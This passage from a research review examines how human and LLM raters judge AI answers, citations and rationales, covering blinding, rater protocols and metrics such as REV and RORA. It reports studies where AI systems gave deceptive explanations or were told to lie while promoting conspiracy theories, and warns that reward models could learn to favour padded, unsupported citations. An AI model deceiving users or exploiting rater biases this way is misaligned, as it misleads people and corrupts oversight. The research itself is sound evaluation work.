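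They recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people:

- One saw only the answer.
- One also saw R1's full trace.
- One saw a summary of the trace.
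- One saw an argument that the answer was right, which a different model had written afterwards.
- One saw arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards.

The table gives the published acceptance rates, with d′ (sensitivity to whether the answer was right) and c (lower for more lenient people) calculated from them.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted, right | Accepted, wrong | d′ | c |
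|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as two-sided arguments did, as measured by d′. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and didn't raise acceptance of wrong ones. The main difference was that people who saw traces were more lenient than those who saw two-sided arguments. The paper draws a sharper contrast than these figures show, concluding that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments really help them tell the difference between right and wrong answers.

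Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and it raised acceptance of right answers more. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements and could be off by 10 points either way, so most of these differences may be due to chance.

People also said whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't. A good explanation might have convinced them, or they might have liked it because they believed the answer. Either way, a developer who collected these ratings would learn a lot about what people believed but little about whether the answer was right. Their judgements of the answer were more accurate when they found the trace unhelpful (67%) than when they found it helpful (56%).

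The link between helpfulness and acceptance was much weaker with two-sided arguments. People accepted 60% of answers when they found the arguments helpful and 51% when they didn't. This makes sense, because someone can find a good objection helpful and then reject the answer.

The helpfulness ratings also support Jacovi and Goldberg's view that people can't judge faithfulness. In 83% of cases, people found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, compared with 57% for the trace. But the model that wrote the argument was given only the question and R1's answer, so it had no information about how R1 reached that answer.

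### Arguments for and against

An earlier experiment found less benefit from two-sided arguments. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool each other, so they were hard to judge. Some people saw no evidence, and others saw passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, or both the passages and the explanation. Their accuracy depended on whether ChatGPT's own verdict was right:

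| Shown with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help. Showing people arguments for both sides removed this problem but lowered accuracy when ChatGPT was right. Since ChatGPT was right about 78% of the time, overall accuracy with two-sided arguments was roughly 69%, compared with 73% for people who read the passages. People who read the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, while people with only the explanation took about one minute.

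Adding the passages to ChatGPT's explanation didn't reliably fix the problem either. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw only the passages. The difference could be due to chance, because each group had just 16 people. People who saw both took as long as those who saw only the passages, so they don't seem to have skipped reading the passages.

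Two-sided arguments can leave people comparing one confident assertion with another. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT repeated that he was third when arguing for the claim and gave his rank as fifth when arguing against it. A reader without a source could only guess which number was wrong. In about 42% of cases, people said they had relied on which side seemed stronger.

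In another 27% of cases, both arguments supported the same answer, even though the researchers had told ChatGPT to argue for opposite sides. People could then accept that answer. This clue may disappear as models get better at arguing for false claims.

The two experiments may disagree less than they seem to. For Si and colleagues, replacing a one-sided explanation with a two-sided one gained 21 points of accuracy when the AI was wrong and lost 14 when it was right. The change therefore improves overall accuracy if the AI is wrong more than

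14 / (14 + 21) = 40%

of the time. For Palod and colleagues, two-sided arguments gained 11.1 points when the AI was wrong and lost 6.3 when it was right, compared with the one-sided argument. The same calculation gives 36%. Their AI was wrong half the time, so two-sided arguments helped overall, while ChatGPT was wrong only 22% of the time, so they didn't.

This calculation matters most when people need to decide whether an answer is right. Developers who measure correctness separately may care more about whether an opposing argument helps raters find flaws in the evidence. Whether it does probably depends on how specific the argument is. In one of Palod's examples, R1 had correctly solved an integral, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one-half, without showing that R1 had made any of them. A rater who took such a list seriously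 could mark down a correct solution.

### Explanations written to deceive

The experiments so far did not involve deliberate deception. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation*. They had 1,192 people judge news headlines with the help of an AI system. Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did, and increased belief in false headlines more than a wrong verdict without an explanation did.

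Explanations persuaded people less when they were logically invalid, meaning that the reason given didn't bear on the verdict. So a person who doesn't know whether a headline is true may still notice that an argument for it is invalid. But without outside information, it is much harder to notice that a valid argument rests on an invented fact. This suggests that blind raters could judge fairly well whether a source supports a claim, because they can read the source, but will have more trouble with rationales whose premises they can't check.

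False arguments can also get better ratings than true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and people rated it more informative when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it.

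That rating doesn't measure only the quality of the evidence, because an argument for a conspiracy theory may seem informative for its surprising details, even to someone who isn't convinced by them. Debunking also produced more of the largest changes in belief, and a later correction could reverse the effect of the false arguments. So the truth had some advantage in changing beliefs, but people didn't rate the truthful conversations more highly.

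### Votes from people who use AI search

Developers also learn from ordinary users, who usually ask a question because they don't know the answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on a website where people asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous AI search systems and chose the one they preferred.

The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of estimating strength from pairwise contests. In a simple form, it gives the odds that answer A beats answer B as

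ln(odds) = s_A − s_B + βx,

where s is the general strength of each system, x is the difference between the answers on some feature, such as the number of citations, and β is how strongly that feature predicts the vote. For the number of citations, β was 0.209, so users tended to prefer answers with more of them.

For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each claim with the page that the system had cited for it. Users seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as ones that supported the claim. On the researchers' normalised scale, one more unit of supporting citations raised the odds of winning by a factor of 1.33 (β = 0.285), and one more unit of irrelevant citations raised them by a factor of 1.31 (β = 0.273).

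Miroyan and colleagues point out that these are only correlations. Longer answers usually contain more claims and so more citations of every kind, and users preferred longer answers (β = 0.334). Some of the apparent preference for irrelevant citations could therefore be a preference for detail. Users also voted on whole answers, and a person may reasonably choose a better answer despite its bad citations.

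Users were also less likely to prefer answers that cited Wikipedia. Some had asked about recent events, for which a news site may be more up to date, so this does not necessarily show poor judgement of sources. For example, one user who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited the sports section of a news outlet to one that cited Wikipedia.

Whatever the reason for the votes, a reward model trained on them could learn to score responses higher for adding citations, whether or not the citations support the text.

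A similar conflict between usefulness and accurate citations appeared in the first generation of AI search systems. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) tested four popular systems, and the answers that people found more useful tended to have a smaller share of citations that supported the text. The paper suggests this is because some systems copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited, which makes accurate citation easy but doesn't always answer the user's question. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have been fooled.

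## Hiding the truth from raters and ordering what they see

Developers may find it easier to control what raters know than to change how raters think. In a blind rating, the rater sees the claim and its citation or rationale, but not the answer key, anyone else's verdict or the name of the model that wrote the answer.

### How much blinding changes scores

The best measurements of rater bias come from clinical trials, where someone has to decide how well each patient has done. In some trials, two people judge the same patients, and only one of them knows who received which treatment. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) collected 21 of these trials, with 4,391 patients, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

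For each assessor, they calculated an odds ratio, the odds of a bad outcome with the new treatment divided by the odds with the control treatment. They then divided the unblinded assessor's odds ratio by the blinded assessor's. A result below 1 means the treatment looked better to the assessor who knew which patients had received it. The average was 0.64, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.96. Suppose a treatment does nothing and half the patients in both groups do badly. A ratio of 0.64 would make it look as if only 39% of the treated patients had done badly.

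In a typical trial, the two assessors still agreed on about 78% of the patients, and changing the verdict on about 3% would have removed the bias. So even if a developer finds high agreement between informed and blind raters, the answer key may still have biased the informed ones.

The unblinded assessors were more lenient with both groups, recording 18% fewer bad outcomes than the blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups. Giving raters an answer key might likewise make them more lenient overall.

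Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, found no such bias. They compared 397 trials of similar treatments, some with blinded assessors and some without, and the average ratio was 1.01. They point out that the trials may differ in more than blinding. For example, trials run under everyday conditions may be less likely to blind assessors and also less likely to find large benefits, which would hide the bias. Comparing two assessors of the same patients avoids this problem, but few trials use two assessors, and those that do may be unusual.

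Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled the research in *The impact of blinding on trial results* and found a ratio of 0.86 for comparisons within trials and 0.82 for comparisons between them. They call the effect modest. The comparisons within trials seem more trustworthy, so the bias is probably real but often smaller than Hróbjartsson's average.

The bias is probably also larger when the outcome is a matter of judgement. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found a ratio of 0.55 for the most subjective outcomes and 0.93 for less subjective ones, although this difference could be due to chance. Graded scales don't remove the bias. According to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, unblinded assessors who used them to score subjective outcomes exaggerated the benefits by 0.23 standard deviations.

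The answer key had a much larger effect on Yeadon's LLM graders. Without it, the odds that they accepted faulty reasoning were about 1.7 times as high for right answers as for wrong ones. The key raised that ratio to about 24, a 14-fold increase, compared with the 1.6-fold increase that corresponds to the clinical trials' average of 0.64. Much of the graders' increase was legitimate given their task, but developers who want to score the reasoning alone have good reason to hide the key.

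### Papers without their results

Some journals have tried hiding results from reviewers, who often seem to judge a study's methods by what it found. *Conclusion-Blind Review* describes a 1977 experiment by Michael Mahoney in which 75 reviewers read manuscripts with identical procedures but different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical views. In a more recent experiment described by VoxEU, researchers rated a study's quality 0.373 standard deviations lower when its result was not statistically significant.

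The size of the effect varies. Raloff reports that in Emerson's experiment with the fake antibiotics paper, 98% of reviewers at one journal recommended the positive version and 71% recommended the version that found no difference. The gap at the other journal wasn't statistically significant.

*Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* (Findley, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the journal *Comparative Political Studies* tried inviting manuscripts that left out the results. Reviewers judged the theory, the research design and the plan for analysing the data. One of the editors explains in Retraction Watch's *We’re blinded by positive results. So what if we removed them?* (2016) that neither the referees nor the editors knew the results when they decided whether to accept a paper.

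The process produced three published papers. One reported null results and another reported partly null results, as we'd expect if reviewers could no longer reject papers for their results. But with only three papers and no comparison group, we can't tell whether the process caused this. One drawback was that reviewers found it hard to discuss what a null result would mean before anyone knew there was one.

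A rater has to see a claim to judge whether a source supports it, so blind rating of citations can hide only whether the claim is true. A journal can hide more from its reviewers by removing a paper's results and leaving the methods intact. Developers can do something similar with worked solutions by removing the final answer, so that the rater scores only the steps. The rater could still finish the calculation, but this removes the easiest shortcut, which is to judge the steps by the answer given.

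### When raters already know

Hiding information doesn't help if raters can work it out. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), researchers tried to conceal authors' identities from journal reviewers and succeeded with 73% of them. The blind reviews scored somewhat higher for quality, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 3.1. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, reviewers could sometimes guess features of the applicants' identities even after researchers had removed identifying details from the applications.

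Even when the answer key is hidden, raters may already know whether some AI claims are true. Suppose a rater has a correctness effect of 25 points for claims they recognise as true or false, and none for the rest. Hiding the answer key would still leave an average effect of about 7 points if they recognise 27% of the claims, and 20 points if they recognise 80%.

Choosing raters who know less about the subject would lower this figure, but they may misread technical sources and are more likely to be swayed by a persuasive rationale.

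LLM graders can also judge many answers correctly without seeing an answer key. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, four small open models scored the truthfulness of answers from 1 to 5. With the key, they scored right answers 3.30 points higher than wrong ones. Without it, the gap was still 1.59 points, so hiding the key removed only about half of it. The gap isn't a bias, because the models were asked to score truthfulness. Stronger models would presumably judge more answers correctly without the key.

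Developers can check how well the blinding worked by asking raters whether they think the claim is true and how sure they are. They should ask this after raters have submitted the evidence score, since asking earlier would draw attention to whether the claim is true. Developers can then look separately at the claims that raters had no opinion about.

Hiding the model's name also seems worthwhile. In an experiment at an academic conference, Uchida (2025) sent each of 657 papers to two reviewers who knew the authors' identities and two who didn't. Blinding reduced the gaps in scores by authors' student status and institution rank. The papers selected blind were about as good as the others, judged by citations and publication five years later. Raters may give a well-known model similar credit for its reputation. In *Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li, 2025), three annotators rated explanations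 without knowing which model had written them, though a rater who uses these models every day might recognise their style.

### Scoring first, then revealing the truth

Developers can also let raters learn the truth, but only after they have scored the evidence:

1. The rater reads the claim and the evidence, scores the evidence and gives a reason.
2. The software locks the score.
3. The rater learns whether the claim is true.
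4. The rater can add a revised score, and the software keeps both scores and the reason for any change.

The journal *BMC Psychology* tried a similar procedure, in which reviewers didn't see the results and discussion until the end of the process (Grant, *Reviewing Results-Free Manuscripts*).

Forensic scientists have developed this idea furthest. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing* (2025), an official investigation blamed part of the error on circular reasoning, and the FBI's laboratory then moved towards a linear approach. An examiner who has already studied a suspect's print may start to see its features in a blurred mark from the crime scene. In linear sequential unmasking, the examiner therefore analyses the mark before seeing the print.

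An expanded version covers other kinds of evidence. Under the rules set out in *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024), experts see only information relevant to their task, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert, for instance, studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. *Operation makalu air crash*, which discusses how experts identify victims from their teeth, gives leading questions to the family, such as whether the dead person had a particular tooth extracted, as an example of strongly biasing information.

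A rater judging a citation might first see the claim and the text of the source, then any reasons the AI system gave, then other raters' verdicts, and finally the answer key. Most raters would never need the last two.

There is plenty of evidence that forensic experts need to be shielded from contextual information. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Some examiners might have changed their minds anyway on seeing the same prints again. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a review that found signs of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

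But these findings are stronger evidence that the bias exists than that controlling the order of information prevents it. An examiner who changes a verdict after hearing about a confession may still do so when a planned sequence puts the confession last. The sequence mainly helps by preserving the verdict the examiner reached before hearing about the confession.

Critics argue that context makes forensic decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) describes a reply by Bill Thompson, whose mathematical model showed that examiners can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person when irrelevant information leads them to accept weaker matches. The court may also hear about a confession directly, so if the confession has already influenced the fingerprint verdict, it counts twice. Correctness likewise counts twice when it biases an evidence score.

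The critics have a stronger point about second looks. A rater who learns that a claim is false may reread the source and find a real mistake, and it seems wasteful to ignore the correction. But corrections can create a correctness effect even if every one of them is right. Take a blind rater who accepts 80% of good evidence and 35% of poor evidence, for true and false claims alike. After learning the truth, the rater rereads only the surprising cases, which are rejected evidence for true claims and accepted evidence for false ones. Suppose rereading fixes half of the errors in these cases and adds no new ones. The acceptance rates become:

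| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | 90% | 80% |
| Poor evidence | 35% | 17.5% |

The correctness effect is now (10 + 17.5) / 2, or about 14 points. The scores are more accurate than before, but they are biased towards true claims because the rater never rechecked the poor evidence they had accepted for true claims or the good evidence they had rejected for false ones. A better design would use the locked score as the main result, or have raters recheck a random sample as well as the cases that surprised them.

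### Separate panels

If separate panels judge support and correctness, neither has to ignore information that only the other needs. One panel sees the claim and the source, and judges whether the source supports the claim. The other sees the claim and an answer key, or does its own research, and judges whether the claim is correct. DeepMind did this with GopherCite's answers to misleading questions.

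Separate panels also prevent a halo effect between the two scores. The single panel in *Rule2Text* was open to this effect because the same annotators rated how accurately and clearly a model had explained a logical rule and whether the rule itself made sense. One of the rules was that if a rocket engine uses hydrogen peroxide, a particular company made it. An accurate explanation of this rule deserves full marks for accuracy even if the rule seems odd, but an annotator who has just called the rule illogical may find it hard to give them.

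Using two panels costs more because two people have to read each claim. It also doesn't stop raters who judge support from drawing on what they already know. If developers want to compare the panels' scores, the panels should be similar in skill. Hróbjartsson and colleagues noted that using different types of assessor, such as nurses and doctors, could distort their own comparison.

Rationales are harder to divide up. One group could check each factual premise without seeing the conclusion, while another checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises if they are true. In the Berlin example, the first group would check where the German parliament sits, and the second would judge whether this settles which city is the capital. The second task is a logic problem with a believable conclusion, so belief bias could still affect it. Replacing "Berlin" and "Germany" with invented names might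 reduce that bias.

### Solve first or read first?

Raters who solve a problem before reading the AI's reasoning have their own standard to judge it by and are harder to mislead. But they may then check only whether the answers match. People in Sun's experiment solved 80.8% of the problems. A rater with that success rate who checked only the final answer would accept about 81% of the flawed solutions with right answers and reject about 19% of the sound ones, which is the error Kumar and colleagues suspect in their LLM grader.

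Reading the rationale first avoids this but makes raters depend on the rationale. They may follow a fluent argument to a wrong answer, or overlook a missing step because they have already read the one after it.

For worked solutions, a reasonable compromise is to have raters check the steps with the final answer hidden, lock that score, and then solve the problem themselves. If their answer differs from the AI's, they can look for the step where the two solutions diverge and record what they find as a revision. Researchers would need to test whether this works better than either simple order. For citations, raters shouldn't need to solve anything, because they can check whether a page contains a claim without deciding whether the claim is true.

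### Instructions and warnings

Instructions are the easiest method to use, and the most important part of them is the question raters answer. "Does the source say this?" directs the rater to the text, while "Are you convinced?" is about a belief that may have come from somewhere else. Developers can make the narrower question harder to evade by asking raters to mark the supporting passage. A rater who can't find one has to notice that the score rests on something else.

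Warnings about bias have worked less well. The students in the experiments by Evans and by Baron and Hershey knew the right rule but often broke it, and the answer key swayed Yeadon's graders despite a warning.

These results don't show that warnings have no effect, because none of the studies compared people or models doing the same task with and without a warning. But Newstead and colleagues did reduce errors by giving more detailed instructions, so explaining what "support" means, with examples of true claims that aren't supported and false claims that are, seems more promising than a general reminder to be fair.

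A warning can also make raters overcorrect. Someone worried about favouring true claims may start marking down the evidence given for them. If other raters still favour true claims, the two biases could cancel out in the average.

### Rating the same answer blind and informed

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* shows how to detect raters who err in opposite directions. Six LLM graders scored the truthfulness of the same answers twice, once blind and once after seeing what six invented people had said about the question. The invented people were all correct, all incorrect or evenly split. Telling the graders the truth is different from showing them these opinions, but the same method would work.

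In the paper's statistical model, a grader's tendency to give a high rating is

α(θ − β) + γd.

Here θ is the quality of the answer, β is how strict the grader is, and α is how strongly the grader responds to quality. The last term applies only to informed ratings, where d is +1 if all the invented people were right, −1 if all were wrong, and 0 if they were split. γ measures how this information changes the grader's score.

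On TruthfulQA, γ was 0.64 when Mistral-7B was the grader. For an answer of fixed quality, this makes the odds of a rating above any given level e^(2 × 0.64) = 3.6 times as high when the people were all right as when they were all wrong. Another grader's ratings barely changed, and the other four graders, including GPT-4o, tended to rate answers higher when the people were wrong, perhaps because an answer looks better next to six wrong ones. Reporting only the average could have hidden most of these differences.

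To test for a correctness effect, researchers could ask raters to score evidence instead of truthfulness, and set d to +1 when they tell the rater that the claim is true and −1 when they say it is false. A positive γ would then indicate that the rater favours the evidence for true claims, and a negative γ would indicate that the rater overcorrects.

Developers should also count the changes in each direction instead of just measuring agreement. Suppose a rater judges the evidence for 1,000 claims, half of them true, with and without the answer key, and gives the same verdict on 900. If seeing the key changes 35 verdicts on true claims from "reject" to "accept" and 15 from "accept" to "reject", acceptance of the evidence for true claims rises by 4 points. If the numbers are reversed for false claims, acceptance there falls by 4 points. The answer key has then added 8 points to the correctness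 effect, even though agreement is 90%.

Paired ratings are easy with LLM graders, which don't remember their earlier scores unless the developer includes them in the prompt. Baron and Hershey found that people remember theirs. Developers could wait several weeks before asking for the informed rating. They could also have some raters score the items again without learning anything new, to measure how much scores change anyway. Alternatively, they could give the blind and informed versions to different people, which takes more raters but leaves no one with an earlier score to remember.

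### Training, benchmarks and expert audits

The best combination depends on what the ratings are for:

| Use | Who scores the evidence | When they learn the truth | Check on the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | LLM graders or paid raters without a key | Never | Paired ratings of a sample before training |
| Benchmark | A panel that sees only the claim and evidence | Never | Paired ratings, published for each grader |
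| Expert audit | Specialists | After locking their scores | Reasons for each revision |

Developers need far too many ratings for training to use an elaborate procedure, but leaving out the answer key takes no extra work. They can reward correctness separately, using another grader. Testing the evidence grader before training starts is worthwhile because a model that has learned to exploit a bias may be expensive to retrain.

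In a benchmark, a correctness effect favours the more accurate system even if its citations are no better. If one system is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and their evidence is equally good, a correctness effect of 25 points gives the first a lead of 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 points in evidence ratings. Separate panels are probably worth the expense, since a benchmark needs fewer ratings than training does and many people may rely on the result.

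Blinding is least likely to work in an expert audit, such as a review of an AI system's medical answers, because the specialists may already know whether a claim is true. They may also need the truth to judge how serious an error is. The most useful protections are therefore locking their first scores and asking them what they believed about each claim. An audit usually covers few enough answers for someone to read the reason for every score change.

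## Choosing test items and correcting the scores

Hiding the answer key does little to reduce bias if raters already know the answer. Researchers can instead choose claims that raters know nothing about, or set a task in which knowing the truth doesn't help. If raters still favour true claims, researchers can try to estimate the bias and subtract it from the scores.

### Invented and obscure subjects

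Raters have no prior beliefs about a place that doesn't exist. Suppose researchers invent a town called Carrowby and write a claim that its public library opened in 1911. They also write two pages from a town guide as possible sources. One gives 1911 as the opening date, and the other describes the reading room without giving a date. Finally, they write two answer keys, one with 1911 and one with 1921.

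Each combination of source and key is one cell of a crossed design. The claim counts as true under the 1911 key and false under the 1921 key, but the rater reads the same claim and source either way, so the evidence is equally good in both cases. This is very hard to guarantee with real claims.

Raters who search for the invented town of Carrowby will find nothing, so researchers have to forbid searching and explain the deception afterwards. Raters also can't check the factual premises of a rationale about the town, so these items suit citations better than rationales. A specialist's knowledge, built up over years, may affect scores more than an answer key that raters have just seen.

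Researchers can use obscure real facts, such as the opening date of a village railway station, without deceiving raters. But raters may still guess whether a claim is true from how plausible it sounds. To check for this, researchers can ask a separate group to guess without any evidence, and drop the claims that the group gets right much more or less often than chance. Obscure facts work less well with LLM graders, because their training data may include those facts. Once researchers publish their test items, later models may be trained on those too.

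### False claims with good sources

Testing specialists on their own subject requires real claims. Researchers can use matched pairs, each with one true and one false claim of the same kind and equally good evidence. For example, two claims might cite the same old census and give its figures as the current populations of two villages. One village still has the same population, while the other has grown by a third. For the versions with poor evidence, the researchers could cite a census page that lists the number of houses but not the number of people.

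This pair includes a false claim with good evidence, a combination missing from the mathematics experiment in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. Superseded textbooks and early news reports that journalists later corrected could supply more claims of this kind.

Another option is to fabricate the evidence. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 false claims based on real news articles, with three pieces of supporting evidence for each. One claim was that a solar eclipse could disrupt phone signals and internet connections across Latin America for several hours. The first draft of the evidence was a comment from someone surprised to learn this. The model criticised and rewrote the draft over several rounds, and by the third, the evidence described a programme on Chile's national broadcaster in which local astronomers explained the danger.

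Two experts in misinformation rated the credibility of 200 pieces of evidence at an average of 3.79 out of 5. In a separate exercise, experts used another five-point scale to rate how clearly the evidence supported the claim. The average was 3.68, and they judged that 90% of the evidence clearly supported the claim. So people can recognise support for a false claim. But there were no true claims for comparison, so these ratings can't be used to detect a correctness effect.

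For the credibility scale, the experts were instructed to use their own knowledge, so their beliefs about the claim could affect their ratings. To check test items, researchers could instead ask, "If this passage were accurate, how strongly would it support the claim?" The people answering should not know which claims are true.

Even a large panel can't confirm that each pair is well matched. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point and 50 people rate each version, the measured difference between two versions could be off by about 0.4 points either way. The average difference across 40 pairs could be off by only about 0.06 points, so researchers can be fairly confident that the true and false claims have equally good evidence on average.

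The drafts and rewrites in Wan and colleagues' dataset also provide weak and strong evidence for the same false claims. GPT-5 rated its belief in the subtlest claims at 1.94 out of 5 without evidence, 1.72 with the first drafts and 3.91 with the third-round rewrites. However, the rewrites were more than twice as long as the drafts and far more likely to name a famous news outlet, so a grader could prefer them without noticing that they gave better support.

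A rater who knows that a claim is false has good reason to suspect that the evidence cited for it is fabricated. Test items that cite real but outdated sources avoid this problem.

### Tasks instead of opinions

Researchers can also replace the question "Is this good evidence?" with a task that has a right answer. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, did this by hiding citations and asking people to put them back.

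The researchers took 100 claims from a fact-checking dataset, such as the claim that Facebook would donate a dollar every time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. Language models wrote an explanation of each verdict, citing numbered passages of evidence. For each explanation, the researchers chose one passage at random and removed its number from the text. Raters then saw the passage and had to select every sentence that should cite it, or answer that none should.

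The score compares the sentences the raters selected with those that originally cited the passage:

- **Precision** is the share of the selected sentences that had cited it.
- **Recall** is the share of the sentences that had cited it that the rater selected.
- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If only one sentence had cited the passage and a rater selects that sentence and another, precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/3. A low average suggests that the citations are in the wrong places, although careless raters would also lower it.

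Five people did the task for each explanation. GPT-4's explanations had an average F1 of 0.63 when people had chosen the evidence and 0.74 when GPT-4 had chosen it. The averages were 0.52 and 0.53 for the older GPT-3.5, and 0.49 in both cases for LLaMA2, an open model.

The same raters also scored each explanation's helpfulness from 0 to 100. When humans chose the evidence, GPT-3.5's explanations scored higher than GPT-4's (72.5 against 66.9), even though GPT-3.5's citations were harder to put back. The difference in helpfulness is only about two standard errors, and GPT-4 did better on both measures when the models chose their own evidence. Still, raters seem able to find an explanation helpful even when its citations are misplaced.

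Language models can do this task too. GPT-4 agreed with people most closely, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-3.5 scored too high, giving 0.83 to the GPT-4 explanations that people had scored at 0.63. When GPT-4 checked every citation instead of one per explanation, only 31% of its own explanations scored well on every citation, even when people had chosen the evidence.

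Xing and colleagues told raters whether each claim was true, but knowing this gives a rater little help in finding the sentence that matches a passage. The bigger weakness is that a passage can match a sentence without supporting it. Suppose a system writes one sentence each about Berlin, Paris and Rome, and cites an article on Berlin's nightlife for the statement that Berlin is the capital of Germany. Raters could easily match the article to the Berlin sentence, so this bad citation would get a perfect score. The task can detect misplaced citations, but researchers still have to ask whether the passage is enough to support the sentence.

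In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) tested human-written explanations of answers to common-sense questions from two datasets, CoS-E and ECQA. In one of the two tasks, people saw only the explanation and the possible answers, and had to guess which answer was right. They guessed correctly for 43% of the explanations from CoS-E and 78% of those from ECQA. A correct guess doesn't prove that an explanation is good, because some explanations give away the answer.

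The other task dealt with this problem. People saw the question, the right answer and two explanations, and chose which, if either, they would give to someone who lacked the background knowledge. The researchers had written one explanation by turning the question and answer into a statement, so it added nothing. People preferred the original explanation for 73% of the questions from ECQA but only 3% of those from CoS-E, and for 92% of the CoS-E questions they wanted neither. Raters had said that 30% of CoS-E explanations provided background knowledge when asked directly in a different set of questions.

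Both explanations in this task are for the same answer, so a preference for true answers can't favour either of them. Developers could use the same comparison for citations by showing raters two sources for one claim. This comparison shows which source is better, but not whether either is good enough.

### Measuring what a rationale adds

Researchers have also tried to automate the comparison with an empty explanation. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, trained two copies of a language model to predict an answer. One copy sees only a restatement of the question and answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The other also sees the rationale. The score is

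REV = log P(answer | restatement and rationale) − log P(answer | restatement).

If the rationale raises the probability of the answer from 0.4 to 0.8, the score is ln 2, or 0.69. A rationale that adds nothing scores about zero, and one that points to a different answer scores below zero. On 250 rationales written by GPT-3, positive scores agreed 80% of the time with human judgements of whether the rationale supported the answer.

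REV can give a high score to a rationale for a wrong answer, which is what developers want if they measure correctness separately. In one test, GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA, a Google model, 59%. Their rationales had similar average REV scores, 0.92 and 0.99, and each model's scores were about the same for right and wrong answers. This doesn't prove that REV is unbiased, because the rationales for right answers may have been better.

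A restatement can give away so much that even a good rationale has little to add. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tried to solve this by starting from the question alone:

RORA = log P(answer | question and rationale, ignoring giveaways) − log P(answer | question).

To find words that give away the answer, the researchers train a small, simple model to guess the answer from the rationale, then identify which words it relies on. Another model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer. The researchers then train the final model on all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from using words that change with the answer.

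One of their questions was whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written rationale pointed out that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. The researchers compared rationales like this with versions that gave away the answer, and got these averages:

| Rationale | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus "The answer is True" | 0.145 | 0.119 |
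| Question and answer restated | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" alone | 0.147 | 0.038 |

On a set of true-or-false questions, REV gave its highest score to rationales that contained no reasons. On another set, where each question had its own answer choices, REV correctly scored human-written rationales well above those without reasons.

RORA also agreed better than REV with human ratings of individual rationales, with a correlation of 0.36 compared with 0.05. But that accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ratings. RORA ranked four models in the same order as people did, so it is probably more useful for comparing systems than for scoring a single rationale.

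Neither measure checks facts, so a rationale with invented premises can score well. Both formulas also depend on how likely the answer seemed at the start. Take an argument that doubles the odds of whatever answer it supports:

| Probability before | Probability after | Score | Change in log odds |
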